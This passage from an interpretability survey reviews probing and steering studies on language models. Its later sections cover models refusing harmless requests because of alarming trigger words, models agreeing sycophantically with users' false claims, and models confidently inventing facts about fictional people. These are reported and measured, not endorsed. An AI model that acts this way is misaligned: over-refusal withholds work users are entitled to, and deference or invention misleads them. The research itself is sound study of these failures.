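Adding up the directions for all the pieces of a phrase isn't a full solution either, because "black hole" and "hole black" would have the same sum, as Gong and colleagues point out. Their method, Concept Lens, constructs a separate direction for each complete phrase. They illustrate it with a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, where the model has to get to "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon".

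The method first applies the Jacobian lens to a hidden state and treats the tokens on the list as possible first pieces. Here "black" came eighth. The model then receives the original prompt along with each of these tokens and completes them into candidates, which might include both "black hole" and "black coffee". Each candidate C goes into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The researchers average the hidden states over the sentence about France, after subtracting their usual values μ_t:

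v_C = Σ α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t)

The sentence and the weights α_t are the same for every candidate, so any difference between two of the vectors v_C must come from the candidates. The Jacobian lens then translates both v_C and the original hidden state. The chosen candidate is the one whose translated vector is closest in direction to the translated hidden state. In the example, this was "black hole".

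The constructed vectors seem to preserve the identity of a word. Gong and colleagues split 500 ordinary words into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", and compared the vector constructed for each word with the Jacobian lens directions for all 500 whole words. The vector matched the correct word in 98.0–99.8% of cases across five models, compared with 29–58% for the direction of the first token alone.

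They then tested 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token. Each concept had a prompt that described it without naming it. A pair counted as a success only if both hidden states matched their own concept better than the other. A direction based only on the first token is identical for both concepts, so it ties on every pair and scores 0 out of 37. Concept Lens separated 26 pairs in Qwen3.6-27B, 25 in Llama-3.3-70B, and between 19 and 26 in three smaller models. Random guessing would separate about nine.

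The remaining tokens explain part of this success. Averaging the directions for all the tokens in a phrase also separated 14 of the 26 pairs that Concept Lens got right in the Qwen model, and 17 of the 25 it got right in the Llama model. For those pairs, detecting something like "hole" might have been enough. The other pairs are better evidence that Concept Lens recovers a complete concept.

Concept Lens also makes mistakes when the right phrase isn't among the candidates. On 2,400 prompts, it put the right concept in the top ten 23–47% of the time, and 80–99% of the time when Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates. So the model may still be representing a concept that is missing from the list. The vectors do affect the model. Replacing one concept's vector with another's brought the other concept's answer into the ten most likely tokens in 28–60% of trials, compared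 with 2–5% for random vectors.

In the test with shared first tokens, the concept is an unspoken step towards some other answer, so the model isn't about to say "black". The natural next experiment would test ambiguity in a token about to be said directly, by applying Concept Lens to two prompts where the next token is "black" and the model then writes "hole" after one and "coffee" after the other.

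### When the tokenizer changes the computation

When a model writes 578 digit by digit, training directly rewards only the current digit at each step. To test whether such a model computes only that digit, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers. The question and the answer could each use single digits or whole numbers, which gave four types of model. Single digits appeared in reverse order, with 578 as 8, 7, 5, so a model never needed to know a later digit to produce the current one.

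They then trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign. In models that answered digit by digit, the probes could read the first digit of the answer, but accuracy for the other two stayed near chance in every layer. In models that answered with one token, all three digits became readable by the last layer, although the units digit was less clear in one of the two types. The format of the question made little difference. So two models could both answer 347+231 correctly but differ in how many digits of the answer the probes could read at the equals sign.

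When the researchers put the digits in their normal order, the first digit could depend on all the others, since 347+252 is 599 but 347+253 is 600. Probe accuracy for the answer's second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 in models that read separate digits, and from 0.12 to 0.69 in models that read whole numbers. Training still rewarded only the current digit, but predicting it correctly now required information about later digits, just as choosing between "a" and "an" requires information about the next word.

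This limits how far we can separate a computation from the format of its output. We can't judge how much of a sum a model has computed at the equals sign without considering how it will write the answer. If two models use different tokenizers, a difference between their hidden states might reflect how they write numbers rather than how they add. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models with different number formats without pointing this out.

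We don't know how large the effect is in ordinary language models, because the experiment used four-layer networks. The later digits may also have been present in those networks even though the probes couldn't read them. The paper cites earlier work in which large models that write numbers as single tokens had separate circuits for the three digit positions, while models that write one digit at a time had only one circuit. That fits the same explanation, but the two groups of models also read numbers in different formats, so the answer format may not be the cause.

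## When does a "reasoning feature" only detect or produce reasoning words?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Words such as "wait", "therefore" and "let's" are much more common in this text, called a chain of thought, than elsewhere. A sparse autoencoder feature that is active on such text might represent a step of reasoning, such as giving up a failed approach, or it might respond only to the word "wait".

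Researchers usually look for reasoning features by comparing two kinds of text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, followed this standard procedure in order to test it. They took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They then ranked the features by

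d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, and kept the top 100. The average d of these candidates was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, the layer and the dataset.

A feature that detects a single word could score just as well. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on every passage that contains "wait" and at 0 on all others, and that the word occurs in 40% of the reasoning passages and 1% of the rest. The means are then 4 and 0.1, s is about 3.5, and d is 1.1. Subject matter is another confound. One of the two reasoning datasets consists entirely of hard mathematics problems, so a feature for equations would also rank highly against web text.

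Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect word detectors in particular. In their simplified model, a hidden state during reasoning is

h = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction of a cue word and g is a random vector, with a length of about 1, spread evenly over many other directions. It stands for all the different ways of wording and carrying out the same kind of reasoning. A sparse autoencoder trained with a penalty λ on its activations shrinks each coefficient by λ/2 and sets any smaller coefficient to zero. Let a and b both be 1, let λ/2 be 0.3, and let g cover 100 directions. The cue word keeps a coefficient of 0.7. The other coefficients are typically around 0.1, so nearly all of them vanish, and the theorem puts the surviving part of their squared length below 0.3%.

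An autoencoder will tend to capture the word rather than the reasoning if the reasoning is spread over many directions. The theorem doesn't show that reasoning is spread out in this way. If the model had a single direction for backtracking, the autoencoder would capture that direction as easily as it captures "wait".

### Responding to a word and promoting it

A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the rebuilt hidden state. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat these as separate roles because a feature can have a clear meaning in one role and not in the other. A feature connected with "wait" could respond to the word after it appears in the text, or make the word more likely to come next. A feature that tracks backtracking should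 be active whenever the model abandons an approach, whatever the wording, and inactive when "wait" has another meaning, as in waiting for a bus.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two word-related roles coincide. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and applied the logit lens to each decoder vector, which gave a list of twenty tokens per feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured the increase in

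(1 − r/|V|) × p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Very few features scored highly on both. A feature for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately made the model write about a girl's messy hair.

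Some of this separation is inevitable, because both scores can be high only if a feature promotes the same tokens that activate it, and a word rarely follows itself. One of the few exceptions responded to "contact" and made the model write "lenses", which was further down the same list. The distinction still matters in practice, because discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't the best for steering it.

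Liu and Deng found a similar progression in the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. Encoder vectors that matched a clear group of input tokens were common in the early layers and practically absent after the first third. Almost no decoder vectors matched a group of output tokens in the first layers, but over half did in the last. The pattern differed in Gemma 2, where decoder vectors matched output tokens in both the early and late layers, because that model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. In such a model, an early feature whose decoder vector resembles "wait" may just reflect a "wait" in the input.

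Deleting a feature can show whether the model needs it, but the result depends on the autoencoder. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features tied to a single word in several models. This significantly affected the word's logit in 178 of the 208 layers they tested. Deletions in early layers acted through the layers that follow, while those in late layers affected the output directly. With one family of autoencoders, however, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank at least 96% of the time.

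A feature tied to a word can still take part in reasoning. In the two-step questions about legs, the direction for the word "spider" was also a necessary step, but there the word named what the model had to work out. "Wait" doesn't name anything in the problem, and a model can change its approach without it.

### Inserting and removing the cue words

Ma and colleagues required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three conditions. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, it must not respond to non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and it must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning. Ranking features by d tests only the first condition.

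To test the second, they found the tokens and short phrases that most strongly activated each candidate, and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They tried several ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or adding the words that usually come before them. They then calculated d again, this time between the altered and the original passages, and classified each feature by its strongest reaction. In the fourteen main configurations (seven combinations of model and layer, each with two datasets), the counts add up as follows:

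| Effect of inserting the tokens | d | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 364 |

Depending on the configuration, 45–90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect. That range may overstate the problem, because it includes the 255 small effects and because taking the strongest of several reactions makes finding an effect more likely. A large d also doesn't mean that the feature became as active as it is on real reasoning. If a feature is barely active on web text, even a weak response will be large compared with the usual variation. Still, 44% of the candidates reacted strongly to a few words in text that contained no reasoning.

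The researchers then took up to twenty of the remaining candidates per configuration, 248 in all, and looked for counterexamples to the claim that each one detects reasoning. They showed Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some passages that activated it, and asked for a hypothesis about what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, which counted if the feature's activation reached at least half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of the feature's top reasoning passages that kept the meaning, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature and could stop once it had three of each kind.

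None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature. Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of "We are given" or "The problem asks".

This is strong evidence that a high rank in a contrast is not enough to call a feature a reasoning feature, but weaker evidence that no candidate had anything to do with reasoning. Features that reacted only slightly to inserted words never reached the paraphrase test, although a feature could respond slightly to "therefore" and still track deduction. The paraphrase test is also very hard to pass. A capable model that searches for exceptions over ten rounds might find three for almost any feature, including one that clearly detects French. Running the same search on some uncontroversial features would show how much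 a score of zero means. Gemini also made the final classification, so the result depends on how it classifies reasoning.

### Steering towards "wait"

Amplifying a feature could make a model backtrack even if the feature only promotes the word "wait", so this effect doesn't show that the feature represents backtracking. The model's output becomes part of its input, and in its training data "wait" often comes before a correction. Once the model has written "wait", a correction is likely to follow, and the rest of the model can produce it in the usual way. Forcing the model to write "wait" would have the same effect without amplifying any feature. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier work had already improved scores on reasoning benchmarks with simple changes to the words a model uses and how long it writes.

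The paper's steering experiment can't establish whether the features contribute to reasoning. It amplified the top three features of one model and tested the model on a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but amplifying one feature reduced the science score from 37.9% to 13.6%, and amplifying another reduced it to 20.2%. The experiment used only one strength, twice the feature's maximum activation, which may have disrupted the model. A feature that contributes to reasoning could also lower scores at that strength.

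In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at whether a backtracking vector merely promotes "wait". They studied a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where it backtracked. To get the vector, they averaged the model's hidden states shortly before these sentences and subtracted the average over the full reasoning texts. The vector worked best when taken from layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, which is usually near the start of the previous sentence. The next token at that point isn't "wait", so the vector is less likely to reflect preparation for saying it.

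They also had the original Llama model read the same texts and built a second vector from its hidden states. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74. Both made the reasoning model write many more backtracking words, and neither did so in the original Llama. To find out whether the vector v from Llama promotes the words directly, the researchers averaged its effect on the logits of the n tokens that contain "wait" or "but":

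score(v) = (1/n) Σ u_w · v

The score was not notably positive. Vectors from later layers did raise these logits but were worse at steering. Ward and colleagues conclude that the layer-10 vector captures something more abstract than the words.

The score rules out only a direct effect of the vector on "wait" through the unembedding. The 22 layers after layer 10 could still transform the vector in a way that makes "wait" more likely. The difference between the two models suggests that something like this happens, because a vector that worked through the unembedding alone should have made "wait" more likely in the original Llama too. The reasoning model may have learned a procedure for reconsidering its approach, or just a habit of writing "wait" in certain situations.

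Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the proportion of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which can't distinguish real backtracking from the words alone. They read the sentences flagged by this measure and judged about 83% to be real backtracking. GPT-4o classified only 63% of flagged sentences as backtracking without steering, and 48% at the two highest steering strengths. Ward and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to GPT-4o putting backtracking in other categories, such as estimating uncertainty. But we would also expect this decline if strong steering added the words faster than the behaviour. Random noise also raised the proportion of "wait" noticeably, though much less than the steering vector did.

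The vector also works badly as a detector. It was present across much of the text, sometimes without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. A useful next experiment would be to steer the model with the vector while preventing it from writing "wait", "but" or "hmm", and have people judge whether the model still changes its approach.

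### Probes for eight kinds of reasoning step

The best evidence that hidden states represent steps of reasoning comes from probes that use the whole state. For *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions to math problems from three models. GPT-5 split the solutions into steps and gave each step one of eight labels: extracting information from the problem, translating it into symbols, breaking the problem into parts, recalling a formula, making a deduction, doing algebra, doing arithmetic, or stating the final answer.

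For each label, the researchers trained a probe to tell these steps from the other seven kinds. They report its performance as AUROC, the probability that a random step of the right kind gets a higher score than a random step of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they trained classifiers that saw only how often each word occurred in the step, or only where the step came in the solution:

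| Information available | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the solution | 0.718 | 0.708 | 0.751 |
| Words in the step | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.802 |
| Hidden states, averaged over the step | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.899 |

The words alone predict the kind of step fairly well. For breaking a problem into parts, which tends to use stock phrases, the word classifier did slightly better than the probe on a second measure. The gap between the last two rows shows that the kind of step is easier to extract from hidden states than from word counts. The word classifier ignores word order and everything that came before the step, while the hidden states reflect both. The gap doesn't show that the hidden states contain anything about the kind of step that a good reader couldn't find in the text, because GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading it.

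Jeong and colleagues used three further controls for vocabulary. In the first, they compared each step with one that had similar words but a different label, and with one that had different words but the same label. If a(x) is the probe's score for step x, then the comparison is

Δ = |a(step) − a(similar words)| − |a(step) − a(same label)|

A positive Δ means the probe groups steps by label more than by wording. The median was positive for all eight labels, but the confidence interval included zero for recall, algebra and arithmetic. The second control used only steps that contained words typical of a different label, and the probes still scored 0.919 in Qwen3-8B. The third used only steps in which digits and mathematical symbols made up 50–75% of the tokens. The probes averaged 0.917 there, but on only 49 steps, and arithmetic scored lowest at 0.816.

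They also held the current token fixed by comparing hidden states at common words such as "so", "is" and "the", which occur in every kind of step. In the early layers of Qwen3-8B, these states were mixed together. From the middle layers onwards they separated by kind of step, and in the final layer they became more mixed again. This fits the general view that middle layers represent the context and the last layers prepare the next token. The separation means that a probe isn't just detecting the current word. It could still be detecting nearby words, because by the middle layers attention has brought information about them to the current word's position.

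The labels are uncertain. Three annotators checked each of 84 steps. GPT-5's label matched the human majority on 64 (76%), and the annotators were unanimous on only 50. Random labelling errors would normally make a probe look worse than it is, but systematic errors could make it look better, for example if GPT-5 labelled steps by their stock phrases and the probe learned to do the same.

None of this shows that the model uses the information. Jeong and colleagues prevented the first token of a step from attending to the thirty tokens before it, which made the hidden state look less like the kind of step that followed. So the preceding text helps create the representation, but the experiment doesn't test whether the representation affects what the model does next. Jeong and colleagues describe the work as mainly diagnostic. To show that the model uses the information, one could swap the direction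 for recalling a formula with the one for arithmetic at a word like "so", and see whether the model starts to calculate where it would otherwise have stated a formula.

### How both results can be right

Ma and colleagues found no single feature that tracks reasoning, and Jeong and colleagues found that a probe can usually recognise the kind of step. These results are compatible if the information is spread over many features. Suppose that 100 features each have an average activation on deduction that is only 0.2 standard deviations higher than on other steps. Each feature alone has an AUROC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing. If their variations are independent, a probe that adds them up separates the steps by

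0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations

which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Ma and colleagues explicitly leave open that reasoning may be distributed in this way, and their theorem suggests that a sparse autoencoder would tend to lose it.

The two studies also set different standards. A probe that scores 0.937 on ordinary solutions can still fail on paraphrases designed to defeat it, and nobody has tested the probes on such paraphrases. The studies also asked different questions, and a direction that separates algebra from recall doesn't necessarily separate reasoning from web text.

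The length of text an autoencoder is trained on also seems to matter. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to rebuild the hidden state at each token, which rewards it for representing individual words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained one on hidden states averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They then chose one feature for each of several kinds of reasoning and tested it on rewritten passages, much as Ma and colleagues had done. With the cue words removed, the new autoencoder's backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages, compared with under 5% for features from two token-level autoencoders. It also responded little to passages that kept the cue words but not the reasoning.

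This is a good reply to the idea that single features can only detect words. But one of their examples of backtracking without a cue is "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". A feature that responds to this sentence may represent a change of plan that the text describes. The model could use a different mechanism when it changes its own approach to a problem, just as Sonnet 4.5 uses different mechanisms to name the language of a passage and to continue the passage. The same doubt applies to Ma and colleagues' study, where the models read reasoning from existing datasets. Jeong and colleagues used each model's own solutions, which is closer to testing what the model does when it reasons.

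Features trained on whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens can also track wording. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, trained an autoencoder to rebuild the text of a reasoning step from a few features and the preceding text. On school-level maths problems, probes on these features predicted whether a step was correct with up to 81% accuracy, compared with 74% for token-level features and 70% for a simple baseline. On harder problems, token-level features did slightly better. The step features were far better at predicting the step's length and first word, as expected, since they were trained to reproduce its text. The paper treats the correctness result as a sign that models partly know whether a step is right before they write it, but that doesn't follow, because the encoder had already read the finished step.

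### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Researchers also look for features that separate good reasoning from bad, which avoids comparing reasoning with web text. Good and bad reasoning should contain similar cue words, but they can differ in other visible ways.

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 2,000 solutions from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program gives each solution a score called a reward. Half the solutions had high rewards and half had low ones. They measured how well the two groups separated with the silhouette, which is close to 1 for tight, distinct clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The silhouette was 0.005 over all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features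 that individually distinguished the groups and mapped the solutions in a few dimensions.

The higher figure is partly circular, since it measures separation on features chosen because they separate the groups. Nagilla and colleagues then examined what the features detected. Of the good solutions, 99% contained a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All of the good solutions properly closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The good solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A classifier given only these three properties reached an AUROC of 0.70, though this varied a lot between test splits. A classifier given only the words reached 0.83, or 0.75 on separate test data. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly detect whether a solution is complete.

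In the same comparison, an existing autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text had no features that passed the same threshold for distinguishing good from bad solutions, and the silhouette stayed at 0.02 or less. So the 0.79 came from training on these particular solutions. The control doesn't show that the rewards were responsible, because an autoencoder trained on unselected solutions to the same kind of problem might have found similar features.

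Completeness is partly related to quality, since a solution that breaks off has no answer to reward and may break off because the reasoning went wrong. But a feature that detects a box around the answer would be equally active on a finished solution that contains a mistake. A fairer comparison would use only finished solutions of similar length, half of them wrong. Jeong and colleagues did something similar with individual steps, applying their probes to ones that contained errors. The probes identified the kind of step almost as well as they did for error-free steps from the same solutions, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.971. A hidden state can therefore show clearly that a model is doing arithmetic even when the arithmetic is wrong.

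## Can the same reply come from different internal causes?

A whole reply, like a single token, can come from different internal causes. A model that writes "I can't help with that" may have recognised a harmful request or may have learned to decline whenever certain phrases appear. "Yes, that's right" may express agreement or deference to the user, and a confident answer may be recalled or invented. Users and overseers need to know the cause because it affects what the model does next time. For instance, a model that declines whenever certain phrases appear will also decline harmless requests that contain them.

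### Refusal and the judgement of harm

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether chat models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they read hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

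Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so the researchers also collected the exceptions, which were harmless requests that the model refused and harmful ones that it answered. They checked whether each exception was closer to the harmful requests the model refused or to the harmless ones it answered. The exceptions grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

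The model refuses both the harmless and the harmful requests in this comparison, so preparation for a word like "Sorry" can't easily explain why its internal states differ at the end of the request. The result at the end of the prompt is harder to interpret because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the model might have misjudged the exceptions. In that case, the later position could still represent harmfulness.

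To test this, Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The two were almost perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1 in their slides. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each represented. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that a judgement of harm would lead to an agreeable word.

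When the request was about making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A vector with no effect would also have left the answer at "No", so a harmful request is a better test of the refusal direction. When the request was about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If that direction had represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

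This is good causal evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the model represents the act of declining, because "No" answers the question rather than declining to answer it. When a reader raised this, Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing words associated with refusal.

The harmfulness direction may still reflect input wording, since harmful and harmless requests use different vocabulary. The harmless requests that models refuse are a partial control because they often contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. But *False Sense of Security* (2025) shows that wording can badly mislead a probe. In one set of tests, probes for malicious requests scored 99–100% on the original test prompts and only 18–37% on cleaned versions. The paper attributes the high scores to trigger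 words and patterns of instruction.

Wording can also cause the refusal itself. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added single words, mostly sexual or violent, to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher with these words than with neutral ones. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have judged the altered request to be harmful rather than refusing out of a habit triggered by the word alone.

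Training experiments give clearer evidence of habit. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the harmful parts from harmful training requests. Models trained on the original requests also refused the harmless remainders, though less often when the wording was further from the original. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models learned from responses that gave the reason for declining without stating the refusal. They refused fewer harmless requests, which suggests that learning the stock statement contributes to the habit.

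Other studies disagree about how distinct refusals of harmful requests are from refusals of harmless ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that the two become distinct in the early layers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, concluded that models can't effectively distinguish the harmless requests they refuse from malicious ones. The choice of token position could explain some of the disagreement, because in Zhao and colleagues' experiment the same requests looked harmless at one token but looked like refused harmful requests a few tokens later.

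Harmfulness may not be a single representation either. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo* reports that different kinds of harm don't converge on one direction in Olmo 3 7B.

### Agreement and deference

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean flattery or excessive agreement with a user. Agreement alone isn't enough to identify it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts its answer towards that cue, and the shift makes the answer less accurate or the model's judgement less independent.

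Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used a simpler definition based on the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the correct answer y\*:

sycophantic agreement: y = c, but c ≠ y\*

genuine agreement: y = c = y\*

If the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is sycophantic. The researchers used only questions the model answered correctly when no user had offered an opinion, so ignorance shouldn't explain its agreement with false claims.

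The direction for each behaviour is the average hidden state with that behaviour minus the average without it. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in general first and distinguish the two kinds later. A third direction, for praising the user, was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

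Both kinds of agreement repeat the user's answer, but the deferential reply is false and the genuine one is true. Because the researchers read the hidden state after the reply, the difference between the two hidden states could represent whether the reply is false rather than whether the model is deferring. Testing a false reply that disagrees with the user, such as 7 when the user says 5, would help separate these explanations. The definition of genuine agreement is also broad, since a model that always defers will agree with true claims too, and those replies would count as genuine.

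Vennemeyer and colleagues then added or subtracted the directions to see whether they could change one behaviour without the others. The figures are average changes across layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement when steered | Largest change in another behaviour | Genuine agreement when steered | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
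| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 2.2 |

The side effects are very small, but the design made that likely. Without steering, the model already agreed with nearly every true claim and hardly any false ones, so agreement with true claims had little room to rise and agreement with false claims had little room to fall. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A single vector meaning "agree more" could produce the same pattern, because adding it would mainly raise agreement with false claims and subtracting it would mainly lower agreement with true ones.

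A harder set of questions gives better evidence because, before steering, the model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its outputs and with true claims in only 6.2%. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour at least 4.5 times as much as any other. For genuine agreement, the ratio was at least 2.9. But this test didn't exclude questions the model couldn't answer, so some of the agreement with false claims may have come from ignorance.

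*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found a less selective effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Buchan told the model to talk like a friend and presented both sides of each topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. On seven topics the model usually agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. Buchan then steered the model using the difference between the hidden states that led to disagreement and those that led to agreement. This cut the sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also cut agreement with facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

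Buchan read the hidden states just before the reply, so this comparison comes closer to holding the next word fixed. The states that led to sycophantic agreement varied along different directions from those that led to factual agreement, and this difference was larger than the difference between random halves of the data. But the sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, like pets and seasons, while the facts were scientific or historical, so the difference might come from the subject matter.

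Buchan suggests that steering affects opinions and facts differently because of something that happens while the model generates its reply. A simpler explanation may be that the model was more likely to agree with the facts before steering, so the same shift in log odds reduced its agreement with them less. Suppose steering lowers the log odds of agreement by 5 in every case. An opinion that starts at 93% agreement falls to about 8%, while a fact that starts at 99.9% falls only to about 87%. Buchan used twenty samples per item, too few to distinguish a starting rate of 99% from one of 99.9%.

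Buchan's direction separates agreement from disagreement, not one kind of agreement from another, so the result isn't a failed replication of Vennemeyer and colleagues' work. But it shows that a vector can reduce sycophancy without being specific to it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) controls for a related problem. It repeats its steering test with the answer options reversed and with steering limited to parts of the text, to distinguish a change in sycophancy from a tendency to answer "Agree".

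A model may also represent deference in more than one way. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained one probe on cases where a model gave in on a fact and another on cases where it gave up a neutral position to endorse an opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, each probe also worked on the other kind of case, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.87. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were only 0.61 and 0.70. Steering vectors also transferred well in Gemma but much less well in Llama. The researchers balanced conversation length and the phrasing of the user's objections, but they acknowledge that other differences between the datasets probably remain.

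### Recall and invention

A model can answer a question about an invented person as confidently as one about a real person. Tuomi gave Phi-2 the prompt "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" and a similar one about a fictional Ludvig von Vogelkirche. Phi-2 wrote that Tesla invented the Tesla coil and that Vogelkirche invented the "first practical electric motor". In the difference between the two hidden states at layer 28, Tesla's side gave words like "alternating" and "electric", while Vogelkirche's gave only fragments of his name, such as "Vog" and "von". Similarly, Marie Curie's name gave "radioactive", while a fictional discoverer's name gave only fragments of that name.

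The fictional name was seven tokens longer than Tesla's, which could have distorted the comparison. Tuomi therefore repeated the comparison with an invented name, Halvard Kessler, that matched the real names in length. The real names still brought up facts, such as "gravity" for Newton, while Kessler's name brought up his surname and unrelated tokens.

These prompts don't lead to the same next word, though. "Tesla" is the first word of the answer "Tesla coil", and "alternating" could start another answer. So part of the readout may just list candidates for the next token, which a matched-output contrast should remove.

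The mountain example is better in this respect. Phi-2 gave Mount Cook, in New Zealand, its real height of 3,724 metres, and gave the fictional Mount Silverhorn a height of about 2,800 metres. The entropy of the next-token prediction, which is higher when probability is spread over more tokens, was 2.14 for Cook and 2.36 for Silverhorn. A user who saw only these values would have little reason to trust one answer more than the other. Internally, Cook's side of the difference gave "volcano", "climbers" and "Peaks", none of which is a plausible start to a height, while Silverhorn's side gave round numbers such as 1100 and 1200. However, Tuomi took the two lists from different layers, and we would expect more possible answers in the later layer, which was used for Silverhorn.

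Even a perfect contrast of this kind would mainly detect whether the model has learned associations with the name. Phi-2 could associate Mount Cook with climbers and still invent its height. As in Tuomi's other contrasts, the examples were hand-picked and the model was small. Tuomi also didn't test whether the associated facts affect the answer. The readings show that the model processes familiar and unfamiliar names differently, but not that it recalls one answer and invents the other.

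Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* using causal interventions on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the name and the city often occur together in its training text. The same association would also lead it to answer correctly when asked where his political career began, so both the wrong answer and the right one would come from recall.

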